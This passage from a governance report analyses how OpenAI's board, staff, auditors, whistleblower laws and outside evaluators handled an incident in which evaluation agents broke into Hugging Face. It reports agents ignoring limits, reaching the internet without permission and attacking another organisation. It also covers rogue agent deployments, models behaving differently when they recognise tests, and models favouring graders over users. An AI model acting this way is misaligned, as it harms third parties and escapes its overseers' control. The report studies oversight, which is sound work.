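| 19 July | Another alert led OpenAI to begin stopping the evaluation | Security staff knew of suspicious activity inside OpenAI |
| 20 July | Investigators found the link to Hugging Face | OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible |
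| 21 July | OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public | Everyone |

On 27 June, two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI had a clear chance to prevent the attack. The staff on call knew which evaluation the activity came from, but they advised that stopping it "was not required" (OpenAI's account, quoted in Not For Private Gain). The evaluation asks agents to exploit flaws in software, so the staff may have mistaken signs of an attack for a normal part of the test.

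The people responding to the July outage blocked a known security fault, removed exposed passwords and other credentials, and later rebuilt the service. But a team had seen some of the agents' messages in late May, and by Axios' account, the staff on call had traced the June alert to the same message board, so at least two groups of employees knew something that the leaders of the July response needed. Rebuilding the service also wiped the stored messages, which might have shown the responders that they were dealing with more than an outage.

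Better monitoring would have helped. OpenAI already used software to read its models' written reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI used what it had learned from the incident to improve the monitor for its review. A page would also have reached only the person on call, as the June alert already had.

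OpenAI has accepted some of the blame. It conceded in its technical report, as Forlini quotes it, that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and wrote in the blog post it published the same day that they "should have".

### What the board committee was told

What OpenAI's staff knew is fairly well established, but the evidence comes largely from OpenAI itself. The company asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7–13 July, so their investigation doesn't test OpenAI's account of the signs in May, the June alert or the first response to the outage.

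Much less is public about what executives and directors knew. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the Safety and Security Committee played any part in these decisions, or whether anyone had told it about the earlier failures to contain the agents. In its August post, OpenAI did not name the person who approved the restart or say when Sam Altman first heard of the warning signs. It had said in July that the committee would oversee the investigation, so the committee presumably knew of the attack by about 21 July. OpenAI announced the appointments of David Vélez and Robin Vince the same day, and outsiders don't know what it had told them about the incident beforehand.

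Zico Kolter's testimony about the committee's influence doesn't fill this gap. He gave it on 12 May, the day the agents' first message appeared.

If the directors heard about the June alert and let the evaluation continue, they misjudged the danger, and OpenAI needs directors who understand such warnings better. If they heard nothing, more capable directors would not have helped. It seems more likely that they heard nothing about the signs in May and June, because even the leaders of the July response did not know what those signs meant. Any failure to tell the board about the outage is harder to excuse, because OpenAI had opened a formal incident that an executive could have reported to the committee's chair the same day.

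### Part-time directors without their own staff

Even if reports arrive promptly, the committee needs staff to read them. OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general require the corporation to give the foundation, free of charge, the people and resources it reasonably needs, but the contract with the details is secret. Not For Private Gain rates this commitment "potentially noncompliant", partly because the committee appears to lack staff. OpenAI may be providing help that it hasn't announced.

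Staff could read incident records between meetings, ask engineers what an entry meant, and compare a safety team's original finding with the version in the board paper. Someone doing this at OpenAI in early July might have noticed that the June alert and the July outage both involved agents misusing the same internal service. A director who works a few days a month is unlikely to make that connection from a summary of either event. Even a member with Christiano's technical background can't easily discover an unreported incident unless he has time to look through the records himself.

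### The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team

The safety information directors receive also depends on how the company organises its safety staff. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, repeated the report and wrote that OpenAI described the change as streamlining before selling shares to the public.

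OpenAI disputed this the next day. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin's publication, The Next Web, which admitted it should have asked for comment before publishing. The company said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when The Next Web added this reply.

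Nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. The disagreement is mostly about whether this amounts to disbanding the Preparedness team, but for a board, whether somebody still puts the findings together matters more. Constantin argued that no single team now has the whole picture. According to OpenAI, Jain could assemble it, but a head of safety with many other duties may have less time for this than a dedicated team.

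The new arrangement may help OpenAI notice some warnings sooner, because a specialist who sits with the cybersecurity researchers will hear about their problems early. The Hugging Face incident shows its weakness, because it involved hacking ability, agents that ignored limits, and poor security in OpenAI's own systems, and specialists in any one of these might have thought their part manageable. OpenAI's head of safety systems had also announced his departure in July, days before the attack, so the committee began overseeing the investigation just as the leadership and organisation of the safety staff were changing.

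### The three-lines model

Many banks and other large companies divide responsibility for risk into three "lines". The first consists of the teams whose work creates the risk and who must control it day to day. At an AI developer, these are the researchers who run training and tests, and the engineers who maintain the computer systems. The second consists of specialists, such as safety, security and compliance staff, who set rules and who advise and monitor the first group. The third is internal audit, which does neither job and tells the board whether the controls work.

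In the Hugging Face incident, the researchers running the evaluation would belong to the first line, and the security staff on call and the Safety Advisory Group mostly to the second. Both groups ultimately answer to the chief executive. If they share a mistaken belief, for example that agents in an evaluation can't reach the internet, or if an executive softens what they report, the directors have no other source of information inside the company. An internal auditor who reports to the board can give them one.

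Having several layers of review can also make people complacent. Researchers may take less care because the safety team will check their work, and the safety team may do the same because it expects an audit. A developer still needs to name the person who must act on each alert.

### How internal audit would work at an AI developer

Internal audit dates from the 1930s and is now standard in listed companies, financial firms and public bodies. Its application to AI developers is the subject of Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. They describe a process in which a chief audit executive ranks the company's risks and proposes a plan of what to examine over the coming months. The board then approves the plan, so executives can't quietly remove an awkward subject from it. Auditors could work at three levels:

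| Level | What auditors would check | How soon findings go out of date | Cost | Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests for dangerous capabilities are reliable, and whether safeguards block harmful output | Soon, as models and methods of attack change | High | High |
| System | Access controls, logging, monitoring and incident response | More slowly | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Who may approve, escalate or override a decision, and what the board hears | Slowest | Low | Low |

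Checking all three levels gives the best protection but takes the most work. Since outside evaluators already test many models, a developer with few auditors would probably learn more by starting with the other two levels. In spring 2026, for example, an auditor at OpenAI could have compared the places where agents ran code with the places the company monitored, and found that the cybersecurity evaluations were not monitored. Another could have asked ten engineers who they would tell if a model reached the internet without permission.

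How much an audit can find depends on what the auditors are allowed to see. Policies and organisation charts would show that OpenAI had an incident response plan. Interviews and incident records would show what staff did with the June alert, and an auditor with access to logs and code could check whether those records were complete. Giving auditors more access also makes a leak of security secrets more likely. Gomez and colleagues suggest limiting this risk by giving auditors different levels of clearance, having them work in a secure room, or ending their access after a set time.

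A company can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm or do both. Using in-house auditors exposes fewer secrets, but they may hesitate to criticise colleagues. An outside firm may be more independent but needs access to sensitive material. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in combining the two, with a chief audit executive inside the company who brings in specialists. This would also help with staffing, because few people know both how to run an audit and how a model is trained.

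Audits have to be frequent enough to keep up with changes at the company. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so roughly three would be released between yearly audits. They favour different frequencies for different subjects. A developer might audit its decision-making once a year and its monitoring every three months. After a serious incident, it might also call for a quick audit before restarting work. Frequent audits take staff away from other work, including safety work.

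The chief audit executive should report to the board, which should also control the internal audit budget and approve any decision to dismiss that executive. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI takes a step in this direction. A developer that signs it must assign responsibility for assessing whether its management of the most serious risks works, and must report the results to its board or an equivalent body, but it can choose the assessor.

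It isn't obvious which of OpenAI's directors the auditors should report to. The agreements with the attorneys general require the corporation's board to have an Audit & Risk committee of independent directors, but Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation that it exists or of who sits on it. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee would be a better recipient for findings about models, because it can halt a release.

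Internal audit works too slowly to replace staff on call. Auditors examine samples, usually after the event, so they would not have stopped the agents on 11 July. But they could have found weeks earlier that nobody was reading the agents' reasoning. Gomez and colleagues also draw on Schuett (2024), who warned that audits may clash with fast release schedules and that auditors may struggle to stay independent in a company dominated by its founders.

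### What twelve developers promise

Most developers' safety frameworks don't commit them to this kind of checking. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 paper by researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, assessed twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from practices in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. It supported each score with quotations and reasons, and suggested an improvement.

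Seven of the twelve developers scored 0% for involving internal audit. The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was also 0%. Anthropic scored 75% because it describes a similar post in detail, while Microsoft, Cohere and G42 each scored 25% for mentioning a related role. The median across all the study's risk governance criteria was 20%.

A developer that matched the highest score among the twelve on each governance criterion would reach 75%. The gap between the median and such a combined best was smaller in the other three parts of the study, which covered identifying, analysing and treating risks. One explanation the researchers offer is that companies can copy governance from established industries, whereas some methods for analysing AI risk don't exist yet. For example, a developer can hire an internal auditor without any new research.

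The scores measure written commitments, and a company may have auditors its framework doesn't mention or promise checks it never carries out. The scores also involve judgement, and the criteria follow a model of good risk management that one of the researchers helped design. Several companies have since changed their rules. Even so, a written commitment gives directors something specific to ask about, and most of these boards had none for internal audit.

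### What a board can require

A board can decide in advance which events it must hear about. A rule to report "serious" incidents would probably have failed at OpenAI in late May, because it depended on someone recognising the agents' internet access as serious. If the rule had instead required staff to tell the committee's chair within 24 hours whenever a model reached the internet without permission, the chair would have learned of the access about six weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Other triggers could include any access to another organisation's systems and any plan to restart work after a security incident.

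Since the incident, OpenAI has been drawing up clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. Its post about these changes doesn't mention any event that staff would have to report to the committee.

Too many triggers would defeat their purpose. Not For Private Gain quotes an OpenAI employee as saying that "related incidents have been happening for a while". If the committee had received a notice about every incident, its part-time members might have stopped reading the notices or asked management for a summary. A board should therefore keep the list of triggers short and have internal auditors check that staff follow it.

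Directors also need to hear from staff directly. OpenAI's 2024 arrangements gave the committee regular contact with "representatives" of the safety and security teams, but if executives choose the representatives, they may choose people who agree with them. A committee can instead let any member of the safety staff write to it without a manager's permission. It can also spend part of each meeting with safety staff without executives present, as audit committees often do with auditors.

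Such access works only if employees feel safe using it. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the committee in October 2026, a week after OpenAI dismissed them from its safety and alignment staff. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. They wrote that the dismissals, and what people had said about them, had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They also reported that Balesni had discussed some of his work with board members while employed, so the directors were reachable. This is one side's account of a disputed dismissal, but if colleagues believe it, they will tell the committee less.

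The committee should choose its own technical advisers. If the corporation lends it employees, those employees' promotions will depend on the executives whose reports they are supposed to question. The foundation could easily pay for independent advisers, since it planned in March to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. Before OpenAI resumed the evaluations in July, an adviser could have spent two days reading the agents' records and talking to the staff who had handled the June alert. Executives may object that every additional person with this access could leak secrets, which is a good reason to keep the group small.

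Finally, a board can insist on seeing disagreements before it decides. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that, before an important decision, a developer record any challenge to it and whether the decision-maker accepted, overrode or ignored that challenge. The challenge should come from someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on the decision going ahead, and anyone who overrides a warning should give a written reason. At Larkfield, the directors would receive the head of safety's objection in its original wording, with the one-in-200 figure on the first page instead of in an appendix.

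Some employees might start objecting to everything to avoid blame later. A board can discourage this by limiting each objection to a page and asking what evidence would change the writer's mind. The rule also doesn't help when everyone involved agrees. On 27 June, it would have helped only if someone on call at OpenAI had thought the evaluation should stop, and it isn't publicly known whether anyone did.

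## What technical staff can do when they disagree

If an employee on call at OpenAI had wanted to stop the evaluation on 27 June and a manager had refused, the employee could have objected in writing, used the company's channel for reporting concerns, or declined to help run the test. They could also have gathered signatures, written to a regulator, spoken publicly or resigned. These later steps tend to reach more people but put the employee's job at greater risk, and the law protects only some of them.

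### Objecting, reporting and refusing

An employee gives up the least by objecting during a review, while the decision is still open, but often nobody has to answer the objection. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets employees ask for a summary of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, which is less than a right to a reply. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that an outside supervisor read each challenge in full, including the challenger's name, while the public sees only a summary. They compare the protection they want for objectors to Toyota's factory rule that any worker may pull a cord to stop the line and must not be punished for it.

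They also propose that developers publish how many decisions changed after a challenge, which they consider more revealing than the number of stops. Outsiders can't otherwise tell what internal objections achieve. Someone at OpenAI presumably argued against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra before the company shelved it, but the public doesn't know who, or how much resistance they met.

An employee whose manager ignores an objection can turn to a formal channel. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, published in October 2024, offers an anonymous hotline, forbids retaliation and recognises employees' right to contact regulators. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of the same month promised staff a way to report breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the board if the complaint concerned the officer. Since the officer also approves releases, many complaints about a release would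 have to go to the board.

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has required developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to let their safety staff report serious dangers anonymously, and to update those staff every month on the investigation. Officers and directors must see the reports and the company's responses at least once a quarter. This gives a board some information that executives haven't selected, but a quarterly summary would reach Larkfield's directors long after a release nine days away.

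Employees who refuse to do the work have less protection. California protects those who refuse to take part in something illegal, but a company can generally dismiss someone who refuses a lawful task they consider reckless. Refusal works best when few other people can do the job. In 2018, nine Google engineers declined to build a security feature that the company needed for sensitive government contracts, and Google postponed the feature. AI agents weaken this leverage, because a manager may be able to give an agent a task an engineer has refused.

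### Petitions and collective pressure

OpenAI's staff won a concession from management in the spring of 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, and his wife had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political fund that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). According to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, employees pressed the head of global affairs about the fund at a tense meeting in May. On 1 June, OpenAI published a post distancing itself from the fund. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) describes the dispute using internal Slack messages.

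The employees got a public statement from OpenAI, but it may have been incomplete. OpenAI says it neither funds nor directs Leading the Future, while Transformer reported that one of the fund's operatives had called the company a "corporate funder" with "a say". *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that seven employees also personally gave more than $215,000 to a rival fund that supports stricter safety rules. Leading the Future had announced more than $100 million in backing.

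A much larger campaign followed in July, after the Hugging Face incident. The petition *Pacing the Frontier* called on the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (ABC7 Los Angeles, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, 2026). A copy of the signatory list from 28 July (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) has 1,134 entries, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The number from OpenAI later reached 394, according to Korbak and colleagues.

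Management largely agreed with the petition. Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, chief research officer and head of safety, and Anthropic's chief executive. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The petition is therefore poor evidence of what staff can achieve against their employer's wishes. Of the first 1,134 signatories, 267, almost a quarter, withheld their names. Some may have disliked publicity, but the anonymous signatures suggest that many employees see a risk even in publicly agreeing with their bosses.

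Nobody had to respond to the petition, but it won support in Congress, including a statement from Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office (2026) calling for mandatory rules. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training partly in response to the petition. But the company had already begun pausing work after the attack on Hugging Face, so the petition probably added to existing pressure.

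The petition also asked little of employers. Its signatories said competition kept any company from slowing down alone. That gives each company a reason to wait for a government to act. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works elsewhere, wrote alongside his signature that he would like developers to start designing the necessary mechanisms voluntarily before a government acts.

American labour law protects most employees who act together over pay and working conditions, but it may not cover a petition about the pace of an industry. California also forbids employers from controlling their employees' political activities. Employees may therefore be better protected when they appeal to the federal government than when they petition Larkfield's chief executive to postpone a release.

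### Reporting to a regulator

Whistleblower laws protect people who report certain kinds of wrongdoing to certain recipients. The table compares the main laws that could apply to an AI developer's staff, along with a federal bill.

| Law or bill | Whom it protects | Which concerns count | Who can receive them |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | California's attorney general, federal authorities, superiors, some colleagues |
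| California's general whistleblower law | All employees | Suspected breaches of any law | Public authorities, superiors, some colleagues |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, for breaches of the AI Act | Employees, contractors, job applicants, former staff | Breaches of the act, and conduct that defeats its purpose | The company, public authorities and, in some cases, the public |
| Sarbanes–Oxley Act (US) | Employees of listed companies and of their contractors | Suspected fraud against investors | Federal agencies, Congress, superiors |
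| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US bill, as introduced) | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, and failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Federal authorities, Congress, the employer |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Qualifying incidents include a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and evading its developer's control. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

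The definition of a covered employee leaves out many people who might notice a danger first. A researcher in pre-training probably doesn't qualify, and neither do contractors, even those hired to test a model for dangerous behaviour. California's general whistleblower law covers the researcher, but only for reports of suspected lawbreaking.

Conduct that is dangerous but lawful is harder to report. At Larkfield, a model that switches off its log in one of every 200 long sessions is worrying, but an employee would struggle to show that it creates a specific danger of 50 deaths. The employee has a stronger case if Larkfield's published framework promises complete logs, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks, so the release might break the law. A developer that promises less therefore gives its staff fewer grounds for a protected report. An OpenAI employee who saw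 a breach of the *Preparedness Framework* but not of the newer *Frontier Governance Framework* might have weaker grounds for this reason.

Another difficulty is that most evidence about a model is confidential. A 2016 federal law protects people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected legal violation. It doesn't cover sharing them with a journalist, or with an outside evaluator who might understand them better than the official would.

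The EU's whistleblower directive offers broader protection than California's SB 53. It covers contractors, and because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, ignoring such a risk can itself be a breach. Authorities generally have to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months, while SB 53 sets no such deadlines for California's attorney general. The directive also protects employees who go public after the authorities fail to act or when the danger is imminent. The European Commission's AI Office opened an encrypted channel for reports in November 2025, and the directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. An engineer in San Francisco could use the channel but might struggle to enforce European protections against an American employer.

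Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal bill in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would fill SB 53's biggest gaps by covering contractors and dangers that break no law. For now, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act gives some protection to staff at publicly traded developers. An employee who believes such a company has misled investors about its safeguards can report this as suspected fraud, but a danger the company has described honestly would not qualify.

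Little is known about what reports to regulators have achieved. California's attorney general must publish anonymised information about reports under SB 53 each year from 2027.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It first said they had broken its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that they allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. On 9 October, OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It has not said what information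 was involved.

The researchers gave a different account in their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, each describing a separate situation. Korbak was the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. He wrote on X that OpenAI had told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. Korbak and colleagues say the company was still writing its policies for such an investigation at the time, and that he tried to follow the policies as they stood.

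Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, which largely means people can follow what a model is doing by reading its written reasoning. According to the letter, he consulted his managers, discussed the work with directors and senior executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove that access. The letter says she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

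All three deny leaking a story to The Information about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They had also heard rumours about a memo to the board, but they say OpenAI never raised it with them. Balesni said on X that he believed they had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term corporate interests.

Outsiders can't tell which account is more accurate. OpenAI has good reason to protect information about a model that can break into computer systems, and it may not be able to describe a leak without repeating it. If staff shared secrets freely, executives would have a reason to give safety researchers less access. But the researchers say OpenAI dismissed people for conduct it had accepted a month earlier, which leaves their former colleagues unsure what is now allowed.

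SB 53 might not have protected Korbak and Balesni. As safety staff they probably count as covered employees, but METR is neither a public authority nor a superior, so the act would not cover what Korbak told METR, even though OpenAI had invited METR in. Balesni's talks with directors are more likely to be protected, provided he was reporting a specific catastrophic danger. A discussion of industry commitments may not qualify.

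The researchers' most practical request was for OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules would also help the company, because it could then identify which rule an employee had broken. An investigator who answered to the Safety and Security Committee instead of management could establish the facts without publishing secrets.

### Speaking publicly and resigning

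Until 2024, leaving OpenAI to criticise it could be very expensive. That May, Vox reported that the company had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused and expected to give up most of his family's wealth. Altman apologised, and OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from them. The company said it had never taken back anyone's earned shares, but the threat alone could have kept people quiet.

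In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies to abandon non-disparagement agreements and to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also wanted protection for staff who went public after other routes had failed. In its policy that October, Anthropic promised not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop anyone from raising safety concerns. SB 53 later required an anonymous internal channel, but it does not protect public criticism, so staff in the United States still largely lack protection for going public.

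Some technical staff have resigned publicly over safety. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling future superhuman systems, left in May 2024 and wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", Fortune (2024) reported. Jacob Coxon, a pre-training researcher, reached far more people when he left Anthropic in September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

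*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Coxon's argument that safety work at the companies was real but inadequate to the pressure on it, and that private companies shouldn't make such decisions alone. He disclosed no secret test result, but two colleagues who stayed at Anthropic made his account harder to dismiss. Evan Hubinger, its alignment science lead, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

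*AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how public attention to AI risk rose sharply in the following days and the chief executives of leading developers called for a slowdown. The executives also promised outside evaluators more access. Coxon may have hastened these announcements, but the summer's incidents and the petition had already made them more likely. None of the announcements gave employees new power to stop a model.

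David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI in October was more directly about how the company makes decisions. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches and called for the rigour of a nuclear plant. In an essay in The Atlantic, he wrote that OpenAI's habit of releasing models and then fixing their problems "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as the systems become more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes the essay and notes that TechCrunch reported no connection with the three dismissals. OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safety measures.

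Robinson knew how OpenAI presented its evidence to the public, so his judgement that its staff had too little time to work carefully deserves weight. But he criticised a culture, which is hard for a director or regulator to act on. An account of one launch that named the test staff skipped and the person who approved skipping it would be easier to check. Confidentiality may explain why critics like Robinson tend to publish general warnings without the details that would prove them.

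### How much power should staff have?

The best argument for giving employees more power is that they can object before harm occurs and know things nobody else does. A director may not know which question to ask, and a regulator may first read about a test months later. Employees also see when practice departs from policy. Senior staff can risk their jobs more easily than most workers can, because many developers compete for experienced researchers.

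Employees' interests still differ from the public's. Many hold shares, and Nolan reported in September that Anthropic was seeking a stock market valuation that could approach $2 trillion and OpenAI more than $1 trillion. An employee whose savings depend on a successful share sale has a reason to play down a fault. Someone who has already sold, or who was already rich, risks less by speaking openly, so whether staff speak up may depend partly on their wealth.

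Staff can also use their power to push for speed. The OpenAI employees who threatened to leave for Microsoft in 2023 defeated a board that was supposed to put safety first. Staff who want an early release can also sign petitions and threaten to resign, and they may outnumber those who want to delay it. Coxon said that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". If he is right, a vote of all its employees wouldn't reliably favour caution.

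Employees also don't answer to anyone outside the company. If a safety researcher blocked a useful medical model on weak evidence, patients could not vote the researcher out. This is a good reason to limit employees' power to a short halt and a guaranteed hearing, after which people with wider responsibilities decide. It is a weaker reason to limit what employees may report, because a mistaken report takes up some of an investigator's time but doesn't stop a whole project, as a mistaken veto can.

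Withholding work may also become less effective. If agents do most of the research, a mass resignation will frighten executives less than it would have in 2023, and employees' knowledge will matter more than their labour. Agents might reduce that knowledge too, since engineers who only approve finished work may not see how a model behaved while doing it. Legal rights to report and to receive an answer would keep some of their value even then.

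### Leaving or staying

Yoshua Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, urged employees who care most about safety to quit. Bengio is a pioneer of deep learning, the method behind today's models, and many of the researchers he addressed had trained with him or on his work. He argued that safety teams aren't slowing the race enough, partly because their work can conflict with the companies' main goal of shipping the next model. He also said that for years he himself had believed that the dangers were remote and that others would fix them, because this let him keep doing work he loved.

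That second argument is hard for anyone inside a company to dismiss. An employee who says "I can do more good here" may be right, but would probably say the same thing if they were wrong. Bengio quotes Coxon's description of colleagues who accept that the race is happening and try to make their own work as safe as possible. Each of them can act reasonably, but together they supply the talent and reputation the race depends on.

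Bengio concedes that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. He also has an interest in where researchers work, since he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that needs them to build AI meant to be safe by design. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work. The funding makes LawZero a more credible alternative, but it doesn't show that a researcher would reduce more risk there than by checking the models that companies are about to use.

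The effect of a resignation depends largely on who would fill the post. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes former colleagues who fear that less conscientious people will replace them if they stop. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the members who care most about an organisation's quality may leave first, so the organisation loses its most effective critics. If five of Larkfield's eight safety researchers resigned over the missing log, the three who stayed might be those who considered it a minor bug.

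Resignations may also have less effect as they become more common, because the public has heard the warning before. Coxon's resignation had more influence because Hubinger and Marks confirmed parts of the warning from inside the company. If both had already left, the public would have heard their statements as the opinions of two more former employees. Staff who stay can also gain influence from the possibility that they will leave, but only if executives believe they would.

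Benton took a middle course and moved to METR. He thinks the public won't support restraint while it can't see what happens inside AI companies, and that independent checks could change this. People who make the same move know from working inside where to look, but they lose their daily access. Others have moved into AI companies. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that he would help design Claude's character, which he could hardly do as effectively from outside.

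Bengio's advice therefore seems too general. A person who can halt a training run, or whose findings reach directors unedited, has a strong reason to stay, much stronger than that of a safety researcher whose work mainly makes models easier to sell and whose warnings have changed nothing in a year. To guard against the self-deception Bengio describes, employees could write down in advance what would make them leave, such as a second model release despite an unanswered objection, and give a copy to someone outside the company who will remind them.

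## What outside evaluators can see, publish and change

Benton's new employer, METR, is one of a few organisations that check AI developers from outside. Until recently, these organisations mostly tested models shortly before release. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access meant to be close to an employee's. They can learn much more about training and internal use than earlier testers could, but the developer still sets most of the terms they work under.

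### Why tests on a finished model miss some risks

Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models before release. For GPT-5, they examined how well the model could work alone for long periods, deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, among other things.

Such tests reveal something about the product that customers will get, but they come too late for dangers that arise before there is a product. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that these tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. (Apollo studies whether models scheme, or covertly work against their developers.) An evaluator who received the finished model months later would have seen neither the agents' messages to one another nor the June alert.

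The risk also depends on the company's procedures. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether agents inside four developers could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it very hard to detect and shut down. One developer might monitor all its training and testing, while another might leave its cybersecurity evaluations unmonitored, as OpenAI did until July. These developers could face different risks even if their models were identical, so nobody could discover the gap by questioning the model.

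Models also sometimes recognise a test. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI found that models behave differently when they are aware of being evaluated or overseen, and that they can increasingly favour what a grader would like over what the user asked for as reinforcement learning goes on. An evaluator with access to checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training, can look for the point at which these changes began. If the evaluator has only the final version, a good score may mean either that the model behaves well or that it has learned what tests look like.

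### The terms that decide whether a finding counts

Suppose Larkfield invites an evaluator in three months before it releases the model that switches off its log. The chief executive chooses the evaluator, and may prefer one known for being easy to work with. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out sensible criteria. Evaluators need expertise in testing the most capable models, and should neither hold equity in the company nor depend on it financially. But Anthropic decides who meets these criteria. OpenAI also approves individual assessors, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* by Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. OpenAI may screen Transluce's staff for security problems, confidentiality problems or conflicts of interest. This screening is reasonable, but a company could also use it to exclude a critic.

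An evaluator paid by Larkfield would have a reason to please it. METR and Transluce accept no fee for these assessments, but developers give METR free tokens, the units in which they sell use of their models. OpenAI also covers Transluce's computing costs and provides devices and desks. Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models, has a closer relationship with OpenAI. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

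Larkfield's evaluator will probably miss the fault if Larkfield supplies only records of short sessions or asks only about biological weapons. Control over an evaluation's scope can therefore matter more than control over its conclusions. METR may set its own priorities at OpenAI, but in the first phase it may do so only within a single training run. Transluce can ask for more access during its work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce has promised to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined.

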